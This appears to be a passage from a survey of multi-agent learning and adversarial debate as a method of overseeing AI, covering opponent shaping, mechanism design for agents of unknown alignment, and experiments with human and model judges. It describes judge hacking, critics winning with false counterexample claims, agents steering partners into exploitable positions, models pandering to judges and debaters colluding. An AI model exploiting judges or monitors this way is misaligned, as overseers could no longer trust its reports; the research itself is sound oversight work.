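Adversarial debate could cycle too. A critic might learn to defeat one style of misleading argument, the generator might drop that style, and the critic might then forget how to answer it. One remedy is to train against stored past versions of the model, as Piche and colleagues did. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes fictitious self-play, which draws opponents evenly from all past versions of the agent. This wastes many games on opponents that are much too weak, so one refinement is to choose each opponent according to how often the agent already beats it.

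Another remedy pulls each player towards a reference policy. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares several choices of reference. A fixed reference, such as the model before training, stops the cycling, but the players then settle at the equilibrium of a game that includes the penalty for moving away from the reference. Savcı instead uses a running average of the player's own past policies. This presumably works because the average of a cycle lies near its centre. In the example above, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by only about 1.005, so a pull of 1% per step towards the centre would turn the outward spiral inward. Savcı proves that the method converges from starting points near the equilibrium, but only conjectures that it converges from any starting point.

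Self-play can also fail because of how the training program groups the scores. Suppose one model plays both sides of a symmetric zero-sum game, and the program scores each output once in each role and compares all the scores in one group. An output that scores 0.5 in one role scores −0.5 in the other. The group's mean is zero, so the output's two advantages are equal and opposite, and they cancel. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that GRPO then gives the model no learning signal from the game. Comparing critiques only with other critiques, as Kenton and colleagues did, avoids this.

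Agents that learn together are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, except in special classes of games. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that no known learning rule is both quick to compute at each step and certain to reach an equilibrium in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) had proved that in some games no rule converges. Biggar and colleagues point out that this proof needs a game with exact numerical coincidences in its payoffs and a demanding definition of convergence. Without those conditions, some rules always converge. One of them moves the players in a straight line towards a chosen equilibrium, but someone has to find that equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no quickly computable rule always converges unless equilibria are easy to find, which complexity theorists doubt.

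### Why naive learners defect

When agents' interests partly conflict, learning may converge easily, but to a bad outcome. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's points first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose B cooperates with a fixed probability p, whatever A does. A's average points are then

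- if A cooperates: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- if A defects: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1

If B cooperates with probability p, defecting earns A an average of (4p + 1) − 3p = p + 1 more points than cooperating. This gain is always positive and is largest when B always cooperates. A naive learner treats its partner's behavior as fixed, so its updates keep making defection more likely. When both players learn this way, they end up with 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

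Playing repeatedly changes the calculation if the partner reacts to what happened before. Suppose B cooperates until A defects once and then defects forever. A discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round, so a point two rounds from now is worth γ² points today. A's totals are

- if A always cooperates: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)
- if A always defects: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 0.5. At γ = 0.5 both totals are 6, and at γ = 0.9 cooperation earns 30 and defection 14.

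Tit-for-tat is more forgiving: it cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. A can exploit this by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a discounted total of 5/(1 − γ²). Always cooperating is therefore a best response to tit-for-tat only when γ is at least 2/3.

These calculations show that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that agents will learn it. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, including one where both players defect forever. Foerster and colleagues trained naive learners on a version with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one player defects. The threshold for γ is again 0.5, and they used 0.96, so cooperating with an unforgiving partner would have earned a much higher return than defecting. The learners still defected almost all the time,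 averaging −1.98 per round. The likely reason is that an agent with random initial weights hardly reacts to what its partner does. Each learner therefore faces a nearly fixed p early in training, and by the time its partner could have learned to reciprocate, both are defecting.

### Learning to influence what others learn

Opponent shaping drops the assumption that the partner is fixed. In the method of Foerster and colleagues, called LOLA, an agent predicts its partner's next learning step and chooses its own policy partly for its effect on that step. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected total rewards and θ₁ and θ₂ their weights. A naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA learner tries to increase

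V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂

Δθ₂ follows the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂, so it is the step a naive partner would take. Its direction depends on θ₁, which gives agent 1 some influence over it.

This influence doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. B's gain from defecting is one plus A's probability of cooperating, so if A cooperates more, B learns to defect more. In the repeated game, however, A's policy also determines how A responds to defection. By punishing defection, A can turn B's next learning step towards cooperation.

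Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round in the repeated game, close to the −1 for full cooperation. They played tit-for-tat about 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. When a LOLA learner was paired with a naive one, it averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54, both better than the scores of two naive learners.

The method takes a lot of computation because it requires calculating how every weight of one agent affects the gradient for every weight of the other. Piche and colleagues note that the computation grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for language models. Two models with a billion weights each would have 10¹⁸ such effects to calculate. LOLA in its basic form also requires access to the partner's weights. Foerster and colleagues tried inferring them from the partner's behaviour in a game where taking a coin of the partner's colour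 harms the partner. Agents with full access took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that had to infer the weights.

LOLA can also move players away from points that would otherwise be stable. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) explains that each agent presses ahead because it expects its opponent to comply. Some researchers suspected that the cause was an inconsistency in LOLA, since two LOLA learners each wrongly assume that the other is naive. But *COLA* (2022) proves that learning rules without this inconsistency can have the same problem.

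Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper form of opponent shaping. They assume that each agent learns to maximise its own reward and is more likely to choose actions that it expects to pay more. Shaping then only requires a change to the advantage in the policy-gradient update. For agent 1's action at time t, the ordinary advantage A₁(t) becomes

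A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

The sum runs over all earlier times k < t and weights recent events most, so it measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1. A₂(t) is agent 2's advantage at time t, and β sets the strength of the shaping.

Take β = γ = 1, and suppose agent 1 does something generous that costs it a point and gives agent 2 three, so A₁(t) = −1 and A₂(t) = +3. The ordinary update would make this action less likely. With Advantage Alignment, the result depends on the past:

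- If agent 1's past advantages add up to +2, the weight is −1 + 3 × 2 = +5, and training reinforces the generous act.
- If they add up to −2, the weight is −1 + 3 × (−2) = −7, and training discourages it more strongly than before.

If the past sum is −2 and an action harms agent 2, with A₂(t) = −3, the added term is +6, so training reinforces retaliation. Duque and colleagues trained agents this way on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues later adapted the method to language models.

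Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero at any equilibrium, so the method won't disturb one the agents have already reached. This is an advantage over LOLA when the equilibrium is good, but permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the theorem implies that the method doesn't push agents out of it. The method also requires access to every agent's rewards during training. A developer who trains all the agents has this information, but a company whose agent bargains with another company's agent usually doesn't.

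With more than two agents, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) multiplies each other agent's advantage by the same past sum and adds the results. An agent that one partner has treated badly would therefore become less generous to all its partners, including those who did it no harm.

An agent can also use its influence over a partner's learning for selfish ends. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) avoided LOLA's second derivatives by updating the shaping agent only after its partner had learned from several games in a row. The shaping agent's reward covers the whole series, so it can learn which early moves lead its partner to learn behavior that benefits the shaping agent. They used this method both to bring about cooperation and to steer partners into exploitable positions.

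### Effort in a team

A developer who controls the whole team can reward it for the joint result, but the incentives then depend on how much of that result each member receives. Economists use the term moral hazard for situations in which people hold back effort that others can't observe. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies the classic analysis of Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, to language agents, and builds a text game on it. Let Y be the team's result, eᵢ the effort of agent i, cᵢ′ the cost of a little more effort and αᵢ the agent's share of the result. A self-interested agent withholds worthwhile effort when

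∂Y/∂eᵢ > cᵢ′ but αᵢ · ∂Y/∂eᵢ < cᵢ′

Suppose four agents write software together and split the team's reward equally. Each can test its own part, which adds 6 points to the shared reward but takes 2 points from that agent alone. A test gives the team a net gain of 6 − 2 = 4 points, but the agent that runs it receives only 6/4 = 1.5 points and loses 2, so it skips the test. If all four skip their tests, they gain nothing, whereas each would have gained 4 points if all had tested.

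Unequal shares wouldn't help. The developer sees only the total, so when it falls by 6, it can't tell who skipped a test. To deter all four agents, each would have to lose at least 2 points when the total falls, or 8 altogether, but only 6 can be taken away. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof of Holmstrom's general result. When agents can vary their effort by small amounts, no rule that always divides exactly what the team produces among its members can make the best level of effort an equilibrium, even for a team of two.

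Holmstrom's solution is to stop balancing the budget. For example, the developer could give each agent 3 points if the total gain from testing reaches 24, and nothing otherwise. An agent that skips its test then saves 2 points but loses 3. But if the other agents skip theirs, the total can't reach 24 and testing is wasted effort, so nobody testing is also an equilibrium.

In AI training, the reward is only a number, so the developer can give every agent the full joint result as its reward. An agent that runs a test then gains 6 points and loses 2 for running it. This corrects the incentive but leaves the problem of credit assignment. If each of the other three agents tests half the time at random, their choices alone make the joint result vary with a standard deviation of about 5.2 points. The agent has to detect its own net gain of 4 points amid that variation. In a team of ten, the standard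 deviation would be 9 points.

Holmstrom also found that competition between agents is useful only for extracting information. By this standard, a critic in a debate is useful only if its arguments give the judge new information.

### Designing rewards for agents of unknown alignment

Mechanism design is the part of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people with private information produce a desired outcome. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents when the designer doesn't know their preferences, abilities, information or beliefs, which together make up an agent's type. The agents report their types, receive instructions and then act, so the rewards must make it worthwhile both to report honestly and to follow the instructions.

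In peer scoring, the designer checks each agent's report against the others' reports. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents and a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, both agents are type H. If it is false, one agent, chosen at random, is type L and the other is type H. The designer wants both agents to take action 1 if the statement is true and action 0 if it is false, but both always prefer action 1.

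An H agent believes that its partner is H with probability 2/3, and an L agent knows that its partner is H. The mechanism treats each report as a forecast of the partner's report and scores it by a rule that favours honest forecasts:

| Agent's report | Partner reports H | Partner reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If its partner is honest, an H agent expects (2/3)(7/9) + (1/3)(1/9) = 5/9 from reporting H, and (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(−1) = 1/3 from reporting L. An L agent gets 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Both types therefore gain 2/9 by reporting honestly. The designer then subtracts a point for action 1, which cancels the agents' preference for it, and sets an unlimited penalty for disobeying instructions.

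Bergemann and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of, but the conditions are demanding. Each type must have different beliefs about the other agents. The designer must know those beliefs and be able to give unlimited rewards without losing anything by it. If two types have nearly the same beliefs, the stakes must be huge. Suppose one type thinks its partner is H with probability 0.50 and another thinks 0.51. If lying could gain an agent 1 point, the designer would have to multiply the scores by about 5,000 to guarantee honesty.

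Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. Suppose one agent always reports H and the other always reports L, whatever their types. Neither gains by switching, since in the table 1/9 is better than −1 and 1 is better than 7/9. The reports then contain no information, and the agents always take action 0, which is wrong half the time.

With coupled rewards, each agent's reward depends on the other's action. Suppose the right action is a number θ that both agents can see but the designer can't. Agent 1 prefers θ + 1, agent 2 prefers θ − 1, and each loses the square of its distance from its preferred number. The designer knows that the biases are equal and opposite but not how large they are. The formula of Bergemann and colleagues then reduces to a penalty on disagreement, such as 4.5 times the squared difference between the two actions. With that penalty, the agents choose θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1,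 and a larger penalty brings their actions closer to θ.

This works because the right answer is halfway between the two preferences. More generally, the biases must lie on a downward-sloping curve that the designer knows, so that one agent's bias reveals the other's. If both agents preferred θ + 1, they would both choose it, and the penalty would be zero. Two models with similar training may well share a bias, which is the same weakness that juries have.

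Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak monitor that can detect a stronger agent's bias but is itself biased. Suppose the strong agent's bias is 0.3, the monitor's is 0.1 and the designer's loss is the square of the error. A monitor that can only approve or reject lets the strong agent act, for a loss of 0.09. A monitor that sets the strong agent's rewards steers it to the monitor's own preferred action, for a loss of 0.01. But if the strong agent had no bias, approving its action would cause no loss, while a monitor that sets rewards would still cause a loss of 0.01. Giving a monitor more control therefore helps only if its bias is small compared with the bias it corrects.

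### Starting habits

Bergemann and colleagues describe their framework as static. Its agents report and act once, whereas real agents act over long periods and a designer may revise the rules along the way. The framework also assumes that agents already have preferences and respond to rewards. In reinforcement learning, however, a reward for honesty has no effect on a model that never gives the honest answer.

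Much of the theory of learning in games also ignores agents' initial behavior, but language models start with habits from earlier training, some of them cooperative. In Malenfant's game, for example, some models help another agent even though they correctly calculate that doing so lowers their own reward.

Such habits can determine which equilibrium the agents learn. Return to the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, and suppose a fraction q of potential partners cooperate until someone defects, while the rest always defect. An agent that follows the first strategy earns 30 against its own kind and 9 against a defector. An agent that always defects earns 14 and 10. The cooperative strategy is better when

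30q + 9(1 − q) > 14q + 10(1 − q)

This holds when q is above 1/17, or about 6%. So a population that starts with even a modest amount of reciprocity could learn to cooperate, while one that starts with almost none would learn to defect. Unconditional cooperation encourages defection, because an agent that defects against a partner who always cooperates gains 2 points per round and isn't punished. We can't tell from the theory how much of a language model's cooperation is reciprocal and how much is unconditional, or how quickly training would change either.

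## Experiments with untrained debaters and fixed judges

The simplest way to test adversarial debate is to use existing models without further training. Researchers prompt them to argue for opposite answers to a question, show the arguments to a judge, and check the judge's verdict against an answer key.

### Debates about a hidden text

The early results depended largely on whether the debaters could show the judge something new. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried short debates on multiple-choice questions about long texts, and the judges became no more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the human debaters had the whole text but the judge did not. Judges were right 84% of the time. They did significantly worse when a single adviser argued for one answer, often because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could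 have pointed out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Michael reports in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern because it means that skill helps the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

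*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. Debate still beat a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But when no text was hidden from the judge, debate gave mixed results compared with a judge model answering alone. Even on the reading questions, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Much of the early success may therefore have come from debaters finding the right quotation, which a judge can use more easily than an argument that requires expertise to follow.

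### Debate against a single adviser

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and the judge can question it before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are in much the same position when they decide whether to accept a model's answer. In most experiments, though, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, to match a debate in which one side is always wrong. A real assistant may be right far more often than that, so the comparison can overstate debate's advantage over consultancy.

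We can calculate the size of this effect from the results that Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people to judge 121 fact-checked claims about COVID-19. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and each session had three rounds in which judges could ask questions. The table combines groups that the paper lists separately.

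| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| a consultant with the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| a consultant with the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Averaged over both kinds of consultant, judges were 60% accurate after consultancy, 10 points lower than after debate. Debate was also 7 points better than no help. But if a consultant is right with probability p and judges react as they did here, the judges' accuracy is 84p + 37(1 − p) percent, which reaches debate's 70% when p is about 0.7. With a more reliable consultant, these judges would have done better with consultancy than with debate.

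Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to compare. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that such experiments don't generalise to other methods of oversight. They propose measuring how far a method favours truthful agents over deceptive ones. A simple version of this measure can be calculated from Rahman and colleagues' data. Consultants convinced the judge 84% of the time when they were right and 63% when they were wrong, a difference of 21 points. In debate, the truthful side won 70% of the time and the other side 30%, a difference of 40 points. If those verdicts were used as rewards, debate would give a model nearly twice the incentive to argue for the truth, regardless of how often consultants are right.

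### Judges who already have a view

Half of Rahman and colleagues' judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. Their views made little difference to their initial accuracy, probably because the claims were quite specific. Someone who believes that masks work, for example, may still not know how well a homemade cloth mask compares with a surgical one.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points from the judges' starting levels in both groups. The difference came mostly from consultancy, which lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63% to 56% and raised that of sceptics from 59% to 64%. A test of whether the two groups responded differently to the two methods was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

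Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. After consultancy, they did worse than if they had always said 50%, which would score 0.25.

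*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with human judges, and it hid no text from them. It covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and then chose again.

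Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, p = .028), while after consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8% (from 41 to 39 among 80 people). The other groups started at 50% or slightly above, so the debate group's low start was probably partly bad luck, and part of its gain may just be a return towards the average. Two more groups also read a debate on their question before discussing it with others. Pooling all three groups gives a rise from about 48% to 59%, and this 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of debate's effect.

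Carro and colleagues also tested whether people would apply what they had learned to a related question. For example, someone who read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft might then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, close to the result for the debated question, but with 89 people this isn't clearly better than guessing.

Confident verdicts were more often right. Among people who had read debates on their own question, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about 28% of verdicts were that confident, so a developer who relied on them alone would have to discard most of the verdicts.

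### Juries

Combining several human judges' votes gave the highest accuracy in the study. Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before debate and 65.3% after it. With unweighted votes, they were right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after.

This gain of nearly 20 points looks much larger than the gain for individuals, but voting itself explains most of the difference. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

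p²(3 − 2p)

Individually, the people in these groups were right about 47% of the time before debate and 61% after. From these numbers, the formula predicts group accuracies of 46% and 66%, close to the results for weighted votes. So a jury helps only after something else, here the debate, has made its members better than chance.

Discussion among the jurors did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the groups that talked for up to ten minutes after reading the debate.

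Panels of language models were less successful. Carro and colleagues prompted each model judge with either a true or a false general belief about the topic, let it read the debate, and then had the panel deliberate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, 54% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When the judges didn't have to agree, 26% of minority judges with the right answer gave it up, while only 18% of those with the wrong answer corrected it.

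Panels of different models did better. Deliberation raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, but their members also had different demographic personas, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Adding more judges had no reliable effect. The earlier formula for correlated errors would predict this, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

### Models as judges

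Debate training would have to rely mostly on model judges, so the results for individual models are particularly important. Carro and colleagues gave models the same debates, without prompting them with a belief:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
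| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 (p = .044) and the loss for the small model Gemma (p < .01) were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to lose about 6 points, but that could be chance (p = .068). It also lost about 8 points after consultancy, so the adversarial format probably didn't cause the loss.

The results were probably weak because most of these models already knew the facts. They had little to learn from the debates and could be persuaded to abandon a correct answer, whereas the human judges were close to guessing and had more to gain. When the models were prompted with false beliefs, they had errors to correct, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%. But Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards the beliefs assigned in its prompt. It may have been following instructions more than judging evidence, since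 it was prompted both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the arguments were good enough.

The COVID-19 study had more encouraging results. GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8% of the time after debate, about the same as the human judges. When Rahman and colleagues gave it the personas of their human participants, it reached 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Debate beat consultancy for every model judge they tested. But the debaters in this study could cite sources they had been given, so the judge could learn more from them.

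### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps. One model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a critic then says whether it agrees. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem, judges whether the solution is right. In one pairing, the debater could solve 62.5% of a set of visual logic puzzles alone, while the judge could solve only 12.5%.

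The measure, macro-F1, averages a score for recognising right answers and a score for recognising wrong ones, so it gives little credit to a judge who approves everything. If 60.8% of the answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table shows results from the updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which added mathematics. In the consultancy column, the proposer also defends its answer, but there is no critic.

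| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | First critique only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
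| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. In mathematics, this was partly because the proposer's defence of its own answer misled the judge. Debate gave gpt-oss no advantage in mathematics over showing the judge only the answer, and the larger Qwen pair's gain was 0.049 over that baseline, compared with 0.155 over consultancy. On logic puzzles, debate beat every baseline by a wide margin.

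Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. Adding rebuttals changed few verdicts, so leaving them out would save compute when judging a fixed set of answers. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues didn't test.

In the original code and logic experiments, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that wasn't enough for debate to help. The judge also had to check the critic's objections. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and mostly summarised the arguments.

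Where debate helped in these experiments, it lowered the share of wrong answers that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in the share of right answers they rejected. Elasky and colleagues consider approving wrong answers the more important error to reduce, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the reasoning behind it. Rejecting a right answer can also do harm, because training then makes that answer less likely.

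A commenter on the updated post objected that macro-F1 can give an uninformed judge a higher score simply for approving fewer answers. For example, if half of all answers are right, a judge who approves 50% of them at random scores 0.50, and one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.14 gain for the larger Qwen pair on code. Accuracy gains were smaller than macro-F1 gains but still significant, at 7.6 points for that pair on code and about 11 points for both pairs on logic.

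The more important objection is that this isn't adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer and gains nothing by winning. Elasky and colleagues accept this. They also found that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and they suspect that judges mostly adopt the critic's opinion without checking it. This works well when the critic is competent and honest, but a critic trained to persuade the judge could easily exploit it.

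### How large a gap debate can bridge

A weaker judge has more to gain from the arguments but is less able to follow them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate could make the judge less accurate if it was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In a later training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a weaker judge gained more from an extra round of debate. Perhaps debate works best when the judge can't solve a problem but can still follow a dispute about it.

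Ordinary debate may fail completely on very hard questions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested debate on expert-level science and general knowledge questions where two strong models disagreed and one was right. A weak judge who read their debates was right 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues then asked the models to look for the source of their disagreement and allowed them to change their answers, which raised the judge's accuracy to 62.1%.

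That improvement depends on the models being honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that a dishonest model could defeat either method. Their method is closer to consensus debate than to a contest, because the judge usually accepts an answer that both models agree on. The result therefore depends mainly on how well the models find the truth together.

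In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones as the gap in ability grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. They compared debate with three other oversight games. For a given gap, debate had the highest success rate of the four, but success fell in all of them as the overseen model became stronger. They also considered nested oversight, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one until the chain reaches the strongest.

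In the researchers' debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more. The researchers expected the debaters' result because each debater's opponent had improved too. They note that the game assumes both debaters will really argue against each other. Two copies of one model could break that assumption if they preferred to cooperate.

### Is the truth easier to defend?

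If lying is as easy as telling the truth, a debate between two equally skilled debaters might not help the judge find the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues looked at this from the debaters' side a year before their study of human judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. The researchers asked four models for their opinions several times, in different wordings, and kept only questions on which their answers were consistent. The models then argued both for and against their own opinions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

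All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may instead have shared the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side of a question in about 78–86% of repeated trials, whichever models were arguing, and models trained on similar text probably agree on many moral questions. When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. So the experiment doesn't show that models argue badly for things they don't believe.

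The experiment also found two tendencies that would matter in training. When told that the judge was likely to disagree with them, the models often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own. When the debaters took turns, the judge usually favoured the one who spoke second. To limit this order effect, researchers often have both debaters write at the same time and then swap the order in which the judge reads their arguments.

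Models are also becoming very persuasive in general. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a strong reason not to rely on a single AI adviser, but it is weaker evidence against debate, where both sides have the same skill and the question is whether that skill helps the truthful side more. Khan and colleagues found that it did when the debaters argued about a text hidden from the judge, but judges' accuracy on Jiang and colleagues' expert-level questions was about chance, which suggests that it didn't help there. The truthful side's advantage therefore probably depends on whether the debaters can reduce their dispute to something the judge can check.

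### Choosing the best of many arguments

Best-of-n selection imitates some of the effects of training without changing any weights. A model writes n answers, and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest reward. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used this method to study how a proposer changes when its answers have to hold up against a critic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each problem therefore required more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500. The judge, a weaker model called Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

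With such a pool, the researchers can calculate the effect of selection without generating new samples. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), best-of-n selection chooses the one with rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that none of the n draws ranks above r, and the second is the probability that all of them rank below r. With N = 50, the chance of selecting the top solution rises from 2% with a single draw to 18% with best-of-10.

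Suppose the judge gives solution A a score of 0.9 and solution B a score of 0.7. After the judge sees the most damaging critique of each, A's score falls to 0.3 and B's to 0.6. To maximize its score, a proposer would choose A if it expected no critique and B if it expected one. The hope is that B is more likely to be correct.

On programming problems, stronger selection without a critic raised the judge's approval while lowering the share of correct solutions, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The critic also helped with formal proofs, but the rebuttal made the results worse. On visual puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points even without a critic.

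Surprisingly, selecting for more damaging critiques made almost no difference on average. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mainly because the judge's scores were averaged over more of them. This would suggest an ordinary critic is enough, but the main experiments covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment couldn't rule out a small effect in either direction. A proposer might also learn to get past an ordinary critic only under much stronger selection.

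One of the published critiques shows how a critic can win for the wrong reason. The problem asks how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposed solution uses a wrong formula. In the smallest case that exposes the error, the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row. It takes one step to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other end, so the right answer is 5, but the formula gives 6. In the strong critique, the critic claimed that the right answer was 4, and the judge's score for the solution fell to zero. In a weaker critique, the critic calculated 6 and concluded that the formula worked in this case, and the score stayed at 0.59. The judge seems to have reacted to the claim of a counterexample instead of checking it, and training would reward a critic for making such claims whether or not they were true.

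Best-of-n selection can't show how such a habit would spread, because it chooses separately for each question and carries nothing over to the next. Experiments without selection show even less about this. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence about debate as a training method, though they think it is sensible to check first how debate works with fixed models.

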